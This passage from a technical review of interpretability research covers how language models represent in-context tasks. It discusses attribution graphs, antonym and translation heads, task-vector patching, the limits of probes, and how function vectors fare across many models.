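The graph doesn't show how the antonym features and the word "small" lead to "large", so it doesn't show whether the model applies a general operation to "small" or retrieves a stored pair. Lindsey and colleagues report that the antonym features seem to act by changing where attention heads attend. Their method holds the attention patterns from the original run fixed, so it can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended there. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen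 and colleagues, 2025) described a way to add explanations of attention to these graphs.

Attention heads that turn words into their opposites could supply such a step. The forum post *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* looked for them in 13 models. A head multiplies whatever it copies by a fixed matrix M. Suppose M turns the vector for "hot", w, into a multiple of the vector for "cold", w′, and also does the reverse:

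Mw = λw′ and Mw′ = λw, with λ > 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

M(w − w′) = −λ(w − w′)

So the difference between the two words is an eigenvector of M with a negative eigenvalue, which means that M reverses its direction and can change only its length. The largest eigenvalues of the highest-scoring antonym heads were almost always negative and nearly real, unlike those of a random sample of heads. One matrix can therefore map each antonym to the other, which adding a fixed offset cannot do. The matrix shows only what a head would do to an adjective if it attended to one, and a high-scoring head might never attend to one on real prompts.

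Attribution graphs also leave out much besides attention. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing* that the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a smaller 18-layer model, replacing all the MLPs with transcoder features preserved the most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. The test prompts were ones that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. When the researchers disturbed a feature, the transcoder predicted the effect one layer later fairly well, but its errors grew over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples come from those successes.

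*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a more specific fault. In small logical networks whose workings the researchers knew, the transcoders sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same output. Common training penalties that limit the number of active features encouraged this. The fault would make a model seem to jump from question to answer more often than it does, but it can't explain why a graph shows an intermediate step. Another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples includes such a step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and features for Texas were active in between. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin,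 so the model used the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

### Subtasks at successive depths

The Dallas prompt chains two facts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, asked whether models also chain two tasks, such as giving a word's antonym and then capitalising it, which turns "fast" into "Slow". They built 15 two-step tasks and tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts contained five demonstrations of the full task and never showed intermediate answers such as "slow".

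Yang and colleagues make two separate claims. The first is that a model extracts the rules for the two steps from the demonstrations at different depths, which they support with interventions. Using Sia and colleagues' method, they blocked attention to the demonstrations from a chosen layer onwards. As they started the block at later layers, the models typically gave the answer to one of the steps at first, such as "slow", and then switched to the full answer, "Slow". Information about the first rule had evidently left the demonstrations at an earlier layer than information about the second.

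In another intervention, cross-task patching, they averaged the hidden states at the last token over 100 prompts for a two-step task and inserted the average into zero-shot prompts for each step alone. In the results for Llama-3.1-8B, 0 means no improvement over the zero-shot prompt and 1 means the accuracy the model reaches with demonstrations of that step:

| Two-step task | First step alone | Second step alone |
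|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then capitalise | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Capital city, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Antonym, then translate into Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Last item of a list, then capital city | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Adjective among verbs, then antonym | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Last item of a list, then first letter | 0.29 | 1.01 |

The average is 0.66, but the high scores in the lower half of the table are weak evidence for separate steps. The zero-shot prompts for capital cities contain only one country, so "give the capital of the last country" and "give the capital" have the same answer, and a state that carried the whole task would also score well. The upper half is more informative because only "slow", not "Slow", is correct for the antonym step. At the best layer, the inserted state made the model give the antonym without capitalising it. The low scores for capitalising and translating show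 that the second rule was harder to separate from the first. Yang and colleagues also chose the best layer for each step separately, so the scores don't show that one state contains two distinct vectors.

The evidence for the second claim, that the model carries out the steps in order, comes only from decoding. The researchers used the logit lens to read the hidden state after each layer. The intermediate answer ranked highest in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it a few layers later. This pattern is consistent with sequential execution, but it doesn't show that the later layers use the intermediate answer. The vectors for "slow" and "Slow" are probably similar, so "slow" could be readable from a hidden state that is moving toward "Slow". To test the claim, researchers could replace "slow" with "tall" in the middle layers and see whether the model answers "Tall", as Lindsey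 and colleagues did with Texas and California.

Other work suggests that models don't always take the steps in turn. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found that, on tasks of the form g(f(x)), models sometimes compute f(x) first and sometimes go directly from x to the answer. They tended to go directly when a simple mapping linked the input's vector to the vector the model uses to score the answer. Some models, including larger ones, could do each step alone but sometimes failed to do both together. Yang and colleagues chose pairs of clearly different steps, which would be easier to tell apart, and note that their method may work less well on similar steps.

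### Separate heads for language and meaning

Researchers can also separate translation into parts, though a model need not perform them one after the other. Dumas and colleagues had changed the output language and the concept independently by patching whole hidden states. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for each part when models translate whole sentences. They tested Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on translation to and from English for ten other languages.

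The researchers corrupted the demonstrations in two ways. One version gave correct translations in a mixture of wrong languages, so it no longer showed the target language. The other gave sentences in the right language that were unrelated to the source sentences, so it no longer showed that the meaning should stay the same. The researchers then scored heads much as Todd and colleagues had, by restoring each head's average output from intact prompts. Because each translation was a whole sentence, they had to choose where to measure the effect, and they picked the token at which the intact and corrupted prompts led to the most different predictions.

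Only five to ten heads, fewer than 1% of the total, had a large effect for either kind of corruption, and they were largely the same across languages. For Gemma-3-12B, the researchers compared the top 5% of heads for language with the top 5% for meaning. Roughly a quarter of each group was also in the other (the shared heads made up 13% of all heads in either group). Two random groups would share about 5%, so the groups are mostly separate but overlap more than expected by chance.

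Lasnier and colleagues next added the average outputs of about 1% of heads from each group to a prompt that contained only a sentence, with no instruction or demonstrations. The model translated about as well as it did when told which languages to use. Adding outputs from only one group gave poor results. The researchers also removed heads while giving the model an explicit instruction. Without the language heads, translation out of English collapsed, and the model switched between languages within a sentence. It still wrote English when translating into English, presumably because English is its default. Without the meaning heads, the model often repeated the source sentence or translated it badly.

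The two groups of vectors may also work differently. When the researchers converted the language vectors into words, they got "French", "Québec" and "France" for French, and "Tanzania" and "Kenya" for Swahili. Such a vector could work largely by making words of one language more likely. The vectors for meaning decoded into fragments from many scripts, and a vector from one pair of languages worked almost as well for most other pairs. These vectors seem to carry something like an instruction to restate the source, which other parts of the network must then apply. They can't contain the meaning of the sentence being translated, because they are averages over many sentences.

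### Copying tokens and copying meanings

The concept induction heads that Feucht and colleagues found carry particular meanings. Llama 2 7B splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to copy the word, a token induction head attends to "window", the next token to copy, while a concept induction head attends to "ane", the last token, where the network usually stores the meaning of the whole word.

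Feucht and colleagues patched both kinds of information between translation prompts. They copied the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt translating the Spanish for "child" into Italian to a prompt translating another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote "child" in Chinese, so the patch had changed the meaning but not the output language. Patching function-vector heads had the reverse effect. Copying their outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made the model translate the German word into English.

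The two kinds of head correspond to the operand and the operation in the antonym graph, but they overlap. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept score also had by far the highest function-vector score. Heads can also behave quite differently on a broad range of text than on the examples researchers used to identify them, according to a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread about the visualisation tool HeadVis.

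A model can copy text by repeating its tokens or by using a representation of its meaning. After the removal of either kind of head, the model could still copy a list of English words using the other method. An accurate copy of ordinary text therefore doesn't reveal which method produced it. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression instead of copying it exactly. The effects of removing token heads were less clear-cut in Pythia-6.9B.

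### An unfamiliar rule on top of ordinary addition

Ye and colleagues used sums with every answer one too high because these are rare in training text. Antonyms and translations are common, so a model can rely on many stored examples of them. To find where the "add one" rule in the six important heads of Gemma-2 (9B) came from, they used path patching, a version of activation patching that changes the information flowing between two chosen components and leaves other routes unchanged.

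They propose the following sequence for "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=".

1. At the first equals sign, the early layers work out the ordinary answer, 2.
2. The next token is 3 instead. Heads that attend to the previous token pick up the expected answer from the equals sign, so the state at "3" can register the mismatch.
3. At the last equals sign, the six function-induction heads attend to the earlier answers and bring back the "add one" rule.
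4. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the ordinary answer, 6, and the model answers 7.

An ordinary induction head retrieves a token, but these heads retrieve the relation between the expected answer and the one that appeared. The researchers found the connections between the groups of heads through interventions, but their description of what passes along those connections, such as the mismatch in step 2, is partly interpretation. They also acknowledge that the circuit doesn't fully account for the model's behaviour. They found the function-induction heads and the heads that feed them in three other models.

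#### Reusing the heads for other rules

Ye and colleagues then tested the same six heads on four other tasks. In the first, the answers were two too high. The second shifted each multiple-choice answer by one letter, so a correct answer of B became C. The third moved single letters two places along the alphabet, and the fourth used addition in base 8. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from the ordinary version of each task greatly reduced accuracy on the changed version and moved the model back towards the ordinary answers. Some accuracy remained in the multiple-choice and alphabet tasks, so other components must also contribute.

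The heads' effects changed with the size of the shift, so they carried more than a signal that the usual answer was wrong. One head contributed mainly when the rule was to add or subtract two, though it also helped with shifts of one by making the unshifted number less likely.

Base 8 shows the limits of the mechanism. For the sums in this test, the answer in base 8 is the same as in base 10 if the last digits add up to less than 8, and otherwise it looks two higher. For example, 60 + 16 is written 76 in both, but 25 + 16 is written 41 in base 10 and 43 in base 8. A model that starts from ordinary addition must therefore decide when to add two. Even with 32 demonstrations, Gemma-2 mostly failed to do so:

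| Last digits add up to | Change needed | Left the ordinary answer unchanged | Made the right change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 8 | None | 93% | Not applicable |
| 8 or 9 | Add 2, which changes both digits | 68% | 16% |
| 10 or more | Add 2, which changes the last digit | 83% | 14% |

When the researchers replaced the outputs of the six heads, the model left the ordinary answer unchanged every time. So the heads supplied the adjustments, but rarely under the right condition. Accuracy alone would hide this problem, because ordinary addition already gives the right answer whenever the last digits sum to less than 8. Single task vectors had similar trouble with two-way translation.

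### Applying a function or looking up associations

However it represents the antonym task, a model must have stored something about how "fast" and "slow" are related, because no calculation turns the letters of one into the other. It is more useful to distinguish between storing each answer separately and storing parts that the model can combine for many inputs.

Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two sets of features. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to look up the last digit of the sum, 5. Together they give 95. The lookup table needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits, to give the last digit of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A model can therefore compute a function from memorised pieces. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children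 learn at school, so its account is not reliable evidence about the method.

The model also uses the same addition features outside written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. This would not happen if the model were recalling the year from a memorised list of citations.

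The lookup table may partly reflect the method used to find it. Researchers from several laboratories, in a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, note that other work found numbers arranged along a helix in transformers, with addition carried out by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of the same task showed table entries instead. The researchers suggest that transcoders can break up a geometric structure because their training preserves information but not its arrangement. They also describe the graphs as execution traces, which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

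Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result into February, all in a single pass through the network. It represents the numbers with circular patterns. It seems to reuse the parts that do ordinary addition rather than count through the months or recall a stored answer.

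Researchers can test whether a model is applying a rule or recalling a stored answer by using associations that exist only in the prompt. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses made-up words whose endings depend on size and number. In one prompt, "big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak", so one big "zud" is "zud-or-um". The model sees three of the four combinations of size and number and must produce the fourth for a new word, "wug". Combining the endings gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The words and endings change with every prompt, so the model can't have memorised the answer.

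Removing a component can also show whether a model stores each association separately or uses one operation for many inputs. If it stores them separately, the removal should affect some pairs and leave others intact. Variengien and Winsor found heads that fit this pattern, retrieving a city only when it had a particular name. If many inputs share an operation, removing it should affect all of them. Off-by-one addition fits this second pattern, since replacing the six heads' outputs undid the rule for every sum.

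A comparable test for antonyms would define a new adjective in the prompt, such as "blick" meaning "slow", then insert the antonym features from a prompt about a different word. If the model answered "fast", the answer could not have come from a stored pair of "blick" and "fast". The model might still have replaced "blick" with "slow" and retrieved the stored pair of "slow" and "fast". Swapping the meaning of "blick" partway through the network, while leaving the word in place, would show whether the later steps use that meaning.

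## Where a task can be read and where it can be moved

To change the meaning of "blick" partway through a network, researchers first have to find the tokens and layers where the model represents it. Probes can check every position in a prompt without disturbing the model, but they can often read a task at positions where patching has no effect. Probe results can therefore be a poor guide to where the model uses the task.

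### Readable at many tokens, movable at one

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues compared probes with patches at the same tokens. They gave lists of questions and answers to Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In the antonym task, for example, "Q: true" is followed on the next line by "A: false". Every demonstration of every task contains the same five tokens: "Q", its colon, the line break, "A" and its colon.

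The researchers trained a linear classifier for each token and layer to identify which of 14 simple tasks a hidden state came from. They used 100 states per task and held back a quarter for testing. They also used Hendel and colleagues' method to patch hidden states into zero-shot prompts at each of the five tokens, searching for the best layer separately for each token.

Once the prompt contained one complete demonstration, the classifiers identified the task almost perfectly at most of the five tokens. But only patching the state at the last colon, just before the answer, reliably made the model do the task. Patching at any other token gave near-zero accuracy on most tasks. The researchers attribute most of the exceptions to answers that begin with the same token as the question.

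To check that the probes weren't just detecting the different words in each task, Li and colleagues repeated the test on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, such as reversing a list or picking its last word, and accuracy stayed high. Some of these tasks still differ in the length of their lists and answers, which a probe could also detect.

A failed patch at an early token has two possible explanations. The state there may lack a usable representation of the task, or later tokens may not read the representation from that position. To separate these, the researchers moved states between different tokens. When they moved the state at the colon after "Q", which comes before the query, to the last colon, it partly restored some tasks. That state must therefore contain some usable information that the model doesn't normally use from that position. So the tokens differ greatly, but only in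 degree.

The readable information also has a similar form across tokens. In the 27-billion-parameter model, classifiers trained only on the other four tokens could identify the task at the last colon. They were right every time for most tasks and 75% of the time for a group of list tasks, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The last colon therefore seems to contain the same general signal as the other tokens, plus something the later layers can use.

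On 12 of the 14 tasks, states taken after more demonstrations transferred the task better. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three items. Even with 32 demonstrations, the transplanted state recovered less than half of the accuracy that the demonstrations gave. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, and that inserting a single state may not start that process. The Qwen3 models they tested also had trouble with counting.

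### Fading over a longer answer

A state inserted at the last colon acts before the model has written anything. The researchers tested how long its effect lasts by using tasks with several outputs, such as giving the antonyms of "fall, everybody, intact". One inserted state was enough for the whole answer on some repeated tasks and list operations, but on others accuracy fell after the first word.

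The effect was shortest when the outputs required different tasks. In one case, the model had to give an antonym and then the maker of a product, turning "opponent, iDisk" into "ally, Apple". The state at the colon made the model do the first task but not the second.

The model seems to form the second task's representation later, at the comma before the second output. The researchers inserted states at that comma while the model was answering a zero-shot prompt. Some came from the last colon of a prompt with eight demonstrations, and others came from the matching comma in such a prompt. The table shows the accuracy of the next output, averaged over the mixed tasks:

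| Model | State from the colon | State from the matching comma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% |

Even the state from the matching comma worked for only one output, and accuracy on any remaining outputs was at most 1.6%. These scores are lower than those for the same kinds of task on their own, so the model may need information from both the colon and the comma.

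Anyone steering a model through a task with several parts would therefore have to intervene again at each boundary. Adding the same vector at every generated token, as Todd and colleagues did in ordinary sentences, might prolong one task but wouldn't switch the model to the next. All this evidence comes from short comma-separated lists, and the boundaries between subtasks are much less clear in ordinary prose.

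### Why a probe and a patch can disagree

A probe finds a pattern that separates the researchers' categories, but the model may rely on a different pattern. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into features much as a transcoder does for MLP outputs. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

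The model may also use information at the probed layer without using the probe's direction. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, found that pushing hidden states along a probe's direction had no effect on behaviour at any strength tested. Replacing the whole state with one from another sentence changed behaviour at particular layers. A null result from steering along a probe's direction therefore doesn't show that the whole state is irrelevant.

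Flexible probes can even score well without reading anything about the input. Nadaf trained small neural networks to predict an object's colour from the hidden states of six models. The right colour was among the network's top ten guesses 82–88% of the time. But when Nadaf randomly reassigned the colours and retrained the networks, they did at least as well (88–99%). There are so few common colours that ten guesses nearly always include the right one.

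The opposite mismatch can also occur, where a vector induces a task whose answer couldn't be read from the model beforehand. Nadaf found this in 10 of 72 combinations of model and task. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, adding a vector for capital cities gave 88% accuracy. Without the vector, the logit lens placed the right capital in its top ten for at most 5.6% of countries. That maximum came at the last layer, where the logit lens reads the model's own output, so the low figure mostly shows that the model wasn't about to name the capital until the vector was added. The test also measured only whether the answer was readable, not whether the identity of the task was.

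### Replacing one position or every demonstrated answer

The starkest mismatch comes from *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, in which Cheng and Zhang tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on eight tasks, including capitalising a word, repeating it, counting its letters and giving its antonym. They averaged the hidden state at one position over ten source prompts, then inserted the average at the same position in a prompt with five demonstrations of a different task. The inserted state therefore had to override visible demonstrations, as in Hendel and colleagues' harder test.

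A probe at the last token of the last demonstration identified the task every time from layer 4 onwards, but transplanting the state at that token never transferred the task at any of the 28 layers. Transplants at the first token of the query also failed at every layer.

Cheng and Zhang then replaced the states at all the demonstrated answers at once. In the pair of tasks they tested most thoroughly, the source prompts capitalised a word and the target prompts repeated it. When they patched layer 8, the model capitalised the word instead of repeating it ("CAT" instead of "cat cat") for 94% of 50 queries. Replacing the demonstrated inputs as well raised this to 96%, while replacing only the inputs gave 0%. With both inputs and answers replaced, transfer fell to 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16.

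Most other pairs of tasks transferred badly. The reported average over all 56 pairs is 16.7%, but the paper's full results table, with both inputs and answers replaced, averages about 12%. Seven pairs reached 50% or more.

The researchers also added random noise to single positions, to see whether the model needed the information there. Together, the experiments give quite different pictures of the same prompt:

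| Position | Best probe accuracy | Accuracy lost after noise | Transfer after transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the last demonstration | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| First token of the query | 83% | 53–100% up to layer 14 | 0% |
| All demonstrated answers together | Not tested | Not tested | 94% for capitalising into repeating |

Researchers therefore need separate evidence to show that task information at a position is decodable, necessary or sufficient. At the end of the last demonstration, information about the task was decodable, but the model could do the task without it, and changing it alone didn't make the model do a different task. The meaning of a claim that researchers have "located" a task depends on which of the three properties they tested, at which position, and on which prompts.

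A token position can be necessary for performing a task even if the model doesn't represent the task there. The first token of the query, for example, is part of the word the model has to transform. If noise prevents the model from reading "cat", it can't capitalise the word, however well it represents the instruction to capitalise. A drop in performance after adding noise there is therefore weak evidence about where the model represents the task.

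#### Why partial replacement seemed to do nothing

Replacing up to seven of the roughly 19 tokens in the demonstrated answers gave at most 1% transfer. Replacing ten gave 10%, and replacing all of them gave 90%. Cheng and Zhang conclude that each position contributes necessary information. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their finding that noise at the end of a demonstration does no harm.

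A vote among the demonstrations would explain both results. Suppose each of n answer tokens adds the same amount c to the logit difference in favour of its own task. After a patch replaces m of them, the difference in favour of the original task is

(n − m)c − mc = (n − 2m)c

With 19 equally weighted tokens, replacing seven reduces the logit difference from 19c to 5c. That is a large change, but the original answer still has the higher logit, so the transfer score is zero. The answer changes only when the patch covers more than half of the tokens. In the experiment the switch came somewhat later, and real tokens surely don't have equal weights, but a score that counts only final answers can make gradual change look like a threshold.

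*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides more direct evidence that single demonstrations have small effects. It examines how three models, including the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, sort sentences into two classes with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". In Llama, replacing one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, while keeping the label, reduced the correct label's advantage in log-probability by 0.23 on average. Patching only the label tokens, in either layers 7–13 or layers 14–20, reproduced about two thirds of the effect.

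### Why the earlier transplants still stand

Cheng and Zhang never replaced the state at the final position, immediately before the answer, so these failures are compatible with Hendel and colleagues' success in transferring tasks with a single state. Hendel and colleagues inserted their task vectors at that final position, and Li and colleagues found that transfer works best there. Cheng and Zhang's single-position tests covered the last token of the last demonstration and the first token of the query at every layer, plus the separator between them at one layer.

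The two sets of results fit together if information moves from the demonstrated answers to the final position. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced this movement in Gemma-2 2B on five tasks. They blocked the information that attention heads carry between chosen positions by substituting states from prompts made of random words. They then looked for a small set of connections that preserved at least 90% of the model's accuracy with ten demonstrations.

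The model needed connections from each demonstrated input to its answer, and from the answers to the final separator. On some tasks it also needed connections between demonstrations. It mostly did not need the earlier separators on ordinary prompts. This may help explain why Li and colleagues could read the task at similar tokens but not transfer it from them, though they studied a later generation of Gemma.

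Each demonstrated answer is therefore one of several inputs to the final position, and by the middle layers the state there has already gathered information from all of them. Heimersheim and Nanda explain more generally that a late component can restore a behaviour on its own because, in the source run, it has already received intact versions of everything before it. The results by layer also fit this account. Once the final position has received information from the demonstrations, changing them should have little effect, and by layer 16 the effect was small.

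The choice of position explains the success of function vectors better than Cheng and Zhang's suggestion that averaging over many prompts captures information spread across positions. Their own failed transplants also used averages over prompts, and each of Hendel and colleagues' task vectors came from a single prompt.

### Do the demonstrations carry output templates?

Cheng and Zhang conclude that models encode templates for the output, such as "one word" or "a word, a separator and a word", rather than abstract tasks. Their main evidence comes from pairs of tasks that differ in output format. Transfer from capitalising ("CAT") to capitalising with a full stop ("CAT.") was 0%, as was transfer from giving a word's length as "5" to giving it as "five". Transfer from "word word" to "word, word" was 90%.

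The full-stop result is weaker evidence for the template hypothesis than it seems. The paper counts an answer as transfer if it is correct for the source task, which here means "CAT" without the full stop. If the transplanted states carried only the rule "capitalise", the model should have kept writing "CAT.", because the target task also requires capitals. That would score 0%. If the states carried the template, the full stop should have disappeared, but it didn't. The full stops may also have shifted the later tokens, so that the patch put states at the wrong positions, in which case the test provides little evidence about either hypothesis.

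Another of the paper's arguments has a similar problem. The researchers moved states from the repeating task into a task where the prompt gives the number of repetitions, as in "cat 3". Transfer was 100% when the number was two and 0% when it was three or four, which they take as strong evidence that templates specify the number of output tokens. But the correct answer to "cat 2" is "cat cat" under both tasks, so a patch with no effect would produce the same scores.

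Some high transfer scores between other tasks are ambiguous too. Capitalising transferred to doubling a number in 100% of cases, but capitalising "7" leaves it as "7", so a model that only stopped doubling and copied the query would also score 100%.

The format tests and the full table of 56 pairs used only ten queries per pair, which adds to the uncertainty. With no successes in ten attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate still extends to about 28%. Only a few of the eight tasks depend on word meaning, and these rarely transferred to anything else. One exception was a change of labels within sentiment classification, from "good" and "bad" to "positive" and "negative", which succeeded in 95% of cases. Since success meant using the source prompt's labels, the states must have carried information about particular words as well as a general template.

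Bakalova and colleagues ran a better test of whether demonstrated answers carry more than a template. They replaced the information passing from those answers to the final separator with information from prompts with shuffled labels, which paired "France" with "London" and "Canada" with "Beijing", for example. If the model took only a template from the demonstrations, it should still have answered correctly, but it failed on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, matching athletes to their sports, it kept more than 90% of its accuracy, so the kind of input and answer was nearly enough for that task.

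Demonstrated answers therefore seem to convey both the rule and the format, in proportions that depend on the task. Cheng and Zhang allow that the model may reason abstractly and use the template only to express the result. But their experiments show that a patch can fail because the formats differ, which is a good reason to match formats before concluding that a model has no general representation of a task.

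### Looking for a planned rhyme

The same problem arises in studies of whether models plan words in advance. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave 14 Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models the first line of a rhyming couplet and tested whether the state at the line break determined the rhyme in the second. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the rhyming word much better from the line break than from the first word of the next line. They then copied in the state from a line with a different ending, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and checked whether the second line rhymed with the new word. At the line break, this clearly worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of completions, though the test used just five pairs of prompts. In the other models that responded, copying worked at the last word of the first line, which suggests that they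 attend to that word when they produce the rhyme. By contrast, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, call implicit planning universal in models with at least one billion parameters. They tested 23 models, but steered each at whichever position worked best, including the last word of the first line. Steering there could simply change the sound that the model later attends to. They also found that the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit it, which is better evidence of preparation but doesn't show that the model stores a plan at the line break.

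## Whether the results hold across models, tasks and prompt formats

Researchers developed function vectors and task vectors mainly on GPT-J, Pythia and the early Llama models, using tasks with short answers and a few similar prompt layouts. A vector may fail in other settings because the format has changed, because the researchers chose the wrong layer or heads, or because the model doesn't represent the task in a form that one vector can capture. Tests on more models, formats and tasks help separate these explanations.

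### Function vectors and task vectors in 36 models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors on 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tested task vectors on 29 of these models, leaving out Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 because of software changes. The tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation between English and other European languages.

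They compared each model's accuracy with a vector and no demonstrations to its accuracy with five demonstrations. The table shows the share of model-task pairs in which the vector recovered at least a given fraction of that accuracy:

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, near-original settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
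| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

All three rows use the best layer for each pair. For the second row, the researchers also varied the number of heads from 2 to 1,024 and the strength of the vector from 0.5 to 64 times the original. In a model with 32 layers, that gives up to 2,048 combinations, and each test had only 50 word pairs. The best of so many scores is probably partly due to luck, so even the second row may overstate how well function vectors work.

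The failures vary by model, method and task, with no simple pattern. Task vectors failed on many tasks in Qwen2 7B but worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Function vectors did especially badly in Gemma 2 27B. In many models they also failed at translation out of English, although translation into English was easier to induce.

The number of heads needed varied just as much. In GPT-J, a vector for capital cities built from two of the model's 448 heads worked almost as well as any larger one. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the capitals vector had no effect until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and accuracy kept rising until it included 512, half the total. This makes it hard to argue that a small set of heads is responsible for the task in Mistral.

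Da Silva and colleagues considered several reasons for the differences but could not confirm any. They compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes, activation functions and context lengths, and found no pattern. Newer models often have a second stage of pretraining on better data, but in OLMo checkpoints from before and after that stage, answers became readable at similar layers. That comparison provides little evidence about function vectors. The amount of training data might also matter, since GPT-J was trained on about 0.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion. To test this, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of text.

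### What a failed vector shows

A vector's failure is weak evidence that a model has no representation of the task. With the same models and tasks, the share of pairs that reached 90% rose from 20% to 52% when the number of heads and the strength changed, so the settings caused the failure for about a third of the pairs.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports that in Qwen3 models, function vectors, like task vectors, tend to work only when they come from the colon before an answer. A vector from another token could therefore fail even if the model has a transferable representation of the task.

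Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, kept the idea of averaging head outputs but changed how they chose the heads. For each task, they averaged every head's output over 50 prompts with ten demonstrations. They then trained one number α per head, between 0 and 1, that sets how far the average t replaces the head's own output o in a zero-shot prompt:

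o ← (1 − α)o + αt

The model's weights stay fixed, so the training adjusts only 1,024 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. On 57 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, this model's average accuracy was 33.2% with ordinary function vectors, 59.1% with task vectors, 76.8% with ten demonstrations, and 90.0% with the trained selection.

Park and colleagues also replaced the averaged outputs with random vectors and trained the selection again. Accuracy was still 82.9%, higher than with demonstrations. The random vectors contained no information about any task, so the training must have supplied it by choosing which heads to disturb and by how much. A flexible enough method can therefore induce a task without finding the model's own representation of it, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that the older methods missed a representation that was already there. Only the seven points of accuracy lost with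 random vectors are clearly due to the head outputs taken from demonstrations.

Da Silva and colleagues adjusted only three settings, so this objection applies less to their successes. Their failures are mainly evidence against the stronger claim that a few heads carry each task in a form that works when added at one position. A model that answers correctly from demonstrations must get information about the rule from them, but it could do so through many heads, at several positions or over several layers, which a single added vector would not reproduce.

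### The same concept in different formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether a model has a separate vector for a task such as "give the antonym" in each kind of prompt. They studied two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They used seven relations, which they call concepts, including antonyms, synonyms, past tenses, and cause and effect. Each relation appeared in open-ended English prompts, open-ended French or Spanish prompts, and English multiple-choice prompts, where the model had to give the letter of the right option.

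They chose one set of heads by activation patching, much as Todd and colleagues had, but averaged the effects over all the formats. They chose a second set without any intervention, by looking for heads whose outputs depend on the concept and not on the format:

1. Record each head's output at the last token of 1,050 prompts, 50 for each combination of concept and format.
2. For each head, compute the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts.
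3. Mark each pair 1 if both prompts show the same concept, whatever their format, and 0 otherwise.
4. Score the head by the rank correlation between the similarities and the marks.

The sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads is a concept vector. (These heads carry relations such as "opposite", unlike Feucht and colleagues' concept induction heads, which carry the meanings of particular words.)

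The two methods selected mostly different heads. In each model, their top-20 lists had at most four heads in common. Their top-100 lists shared more, between 6 and 39 heads, which is roughly three to seven times the overlap expected by chance in models of these sizes.

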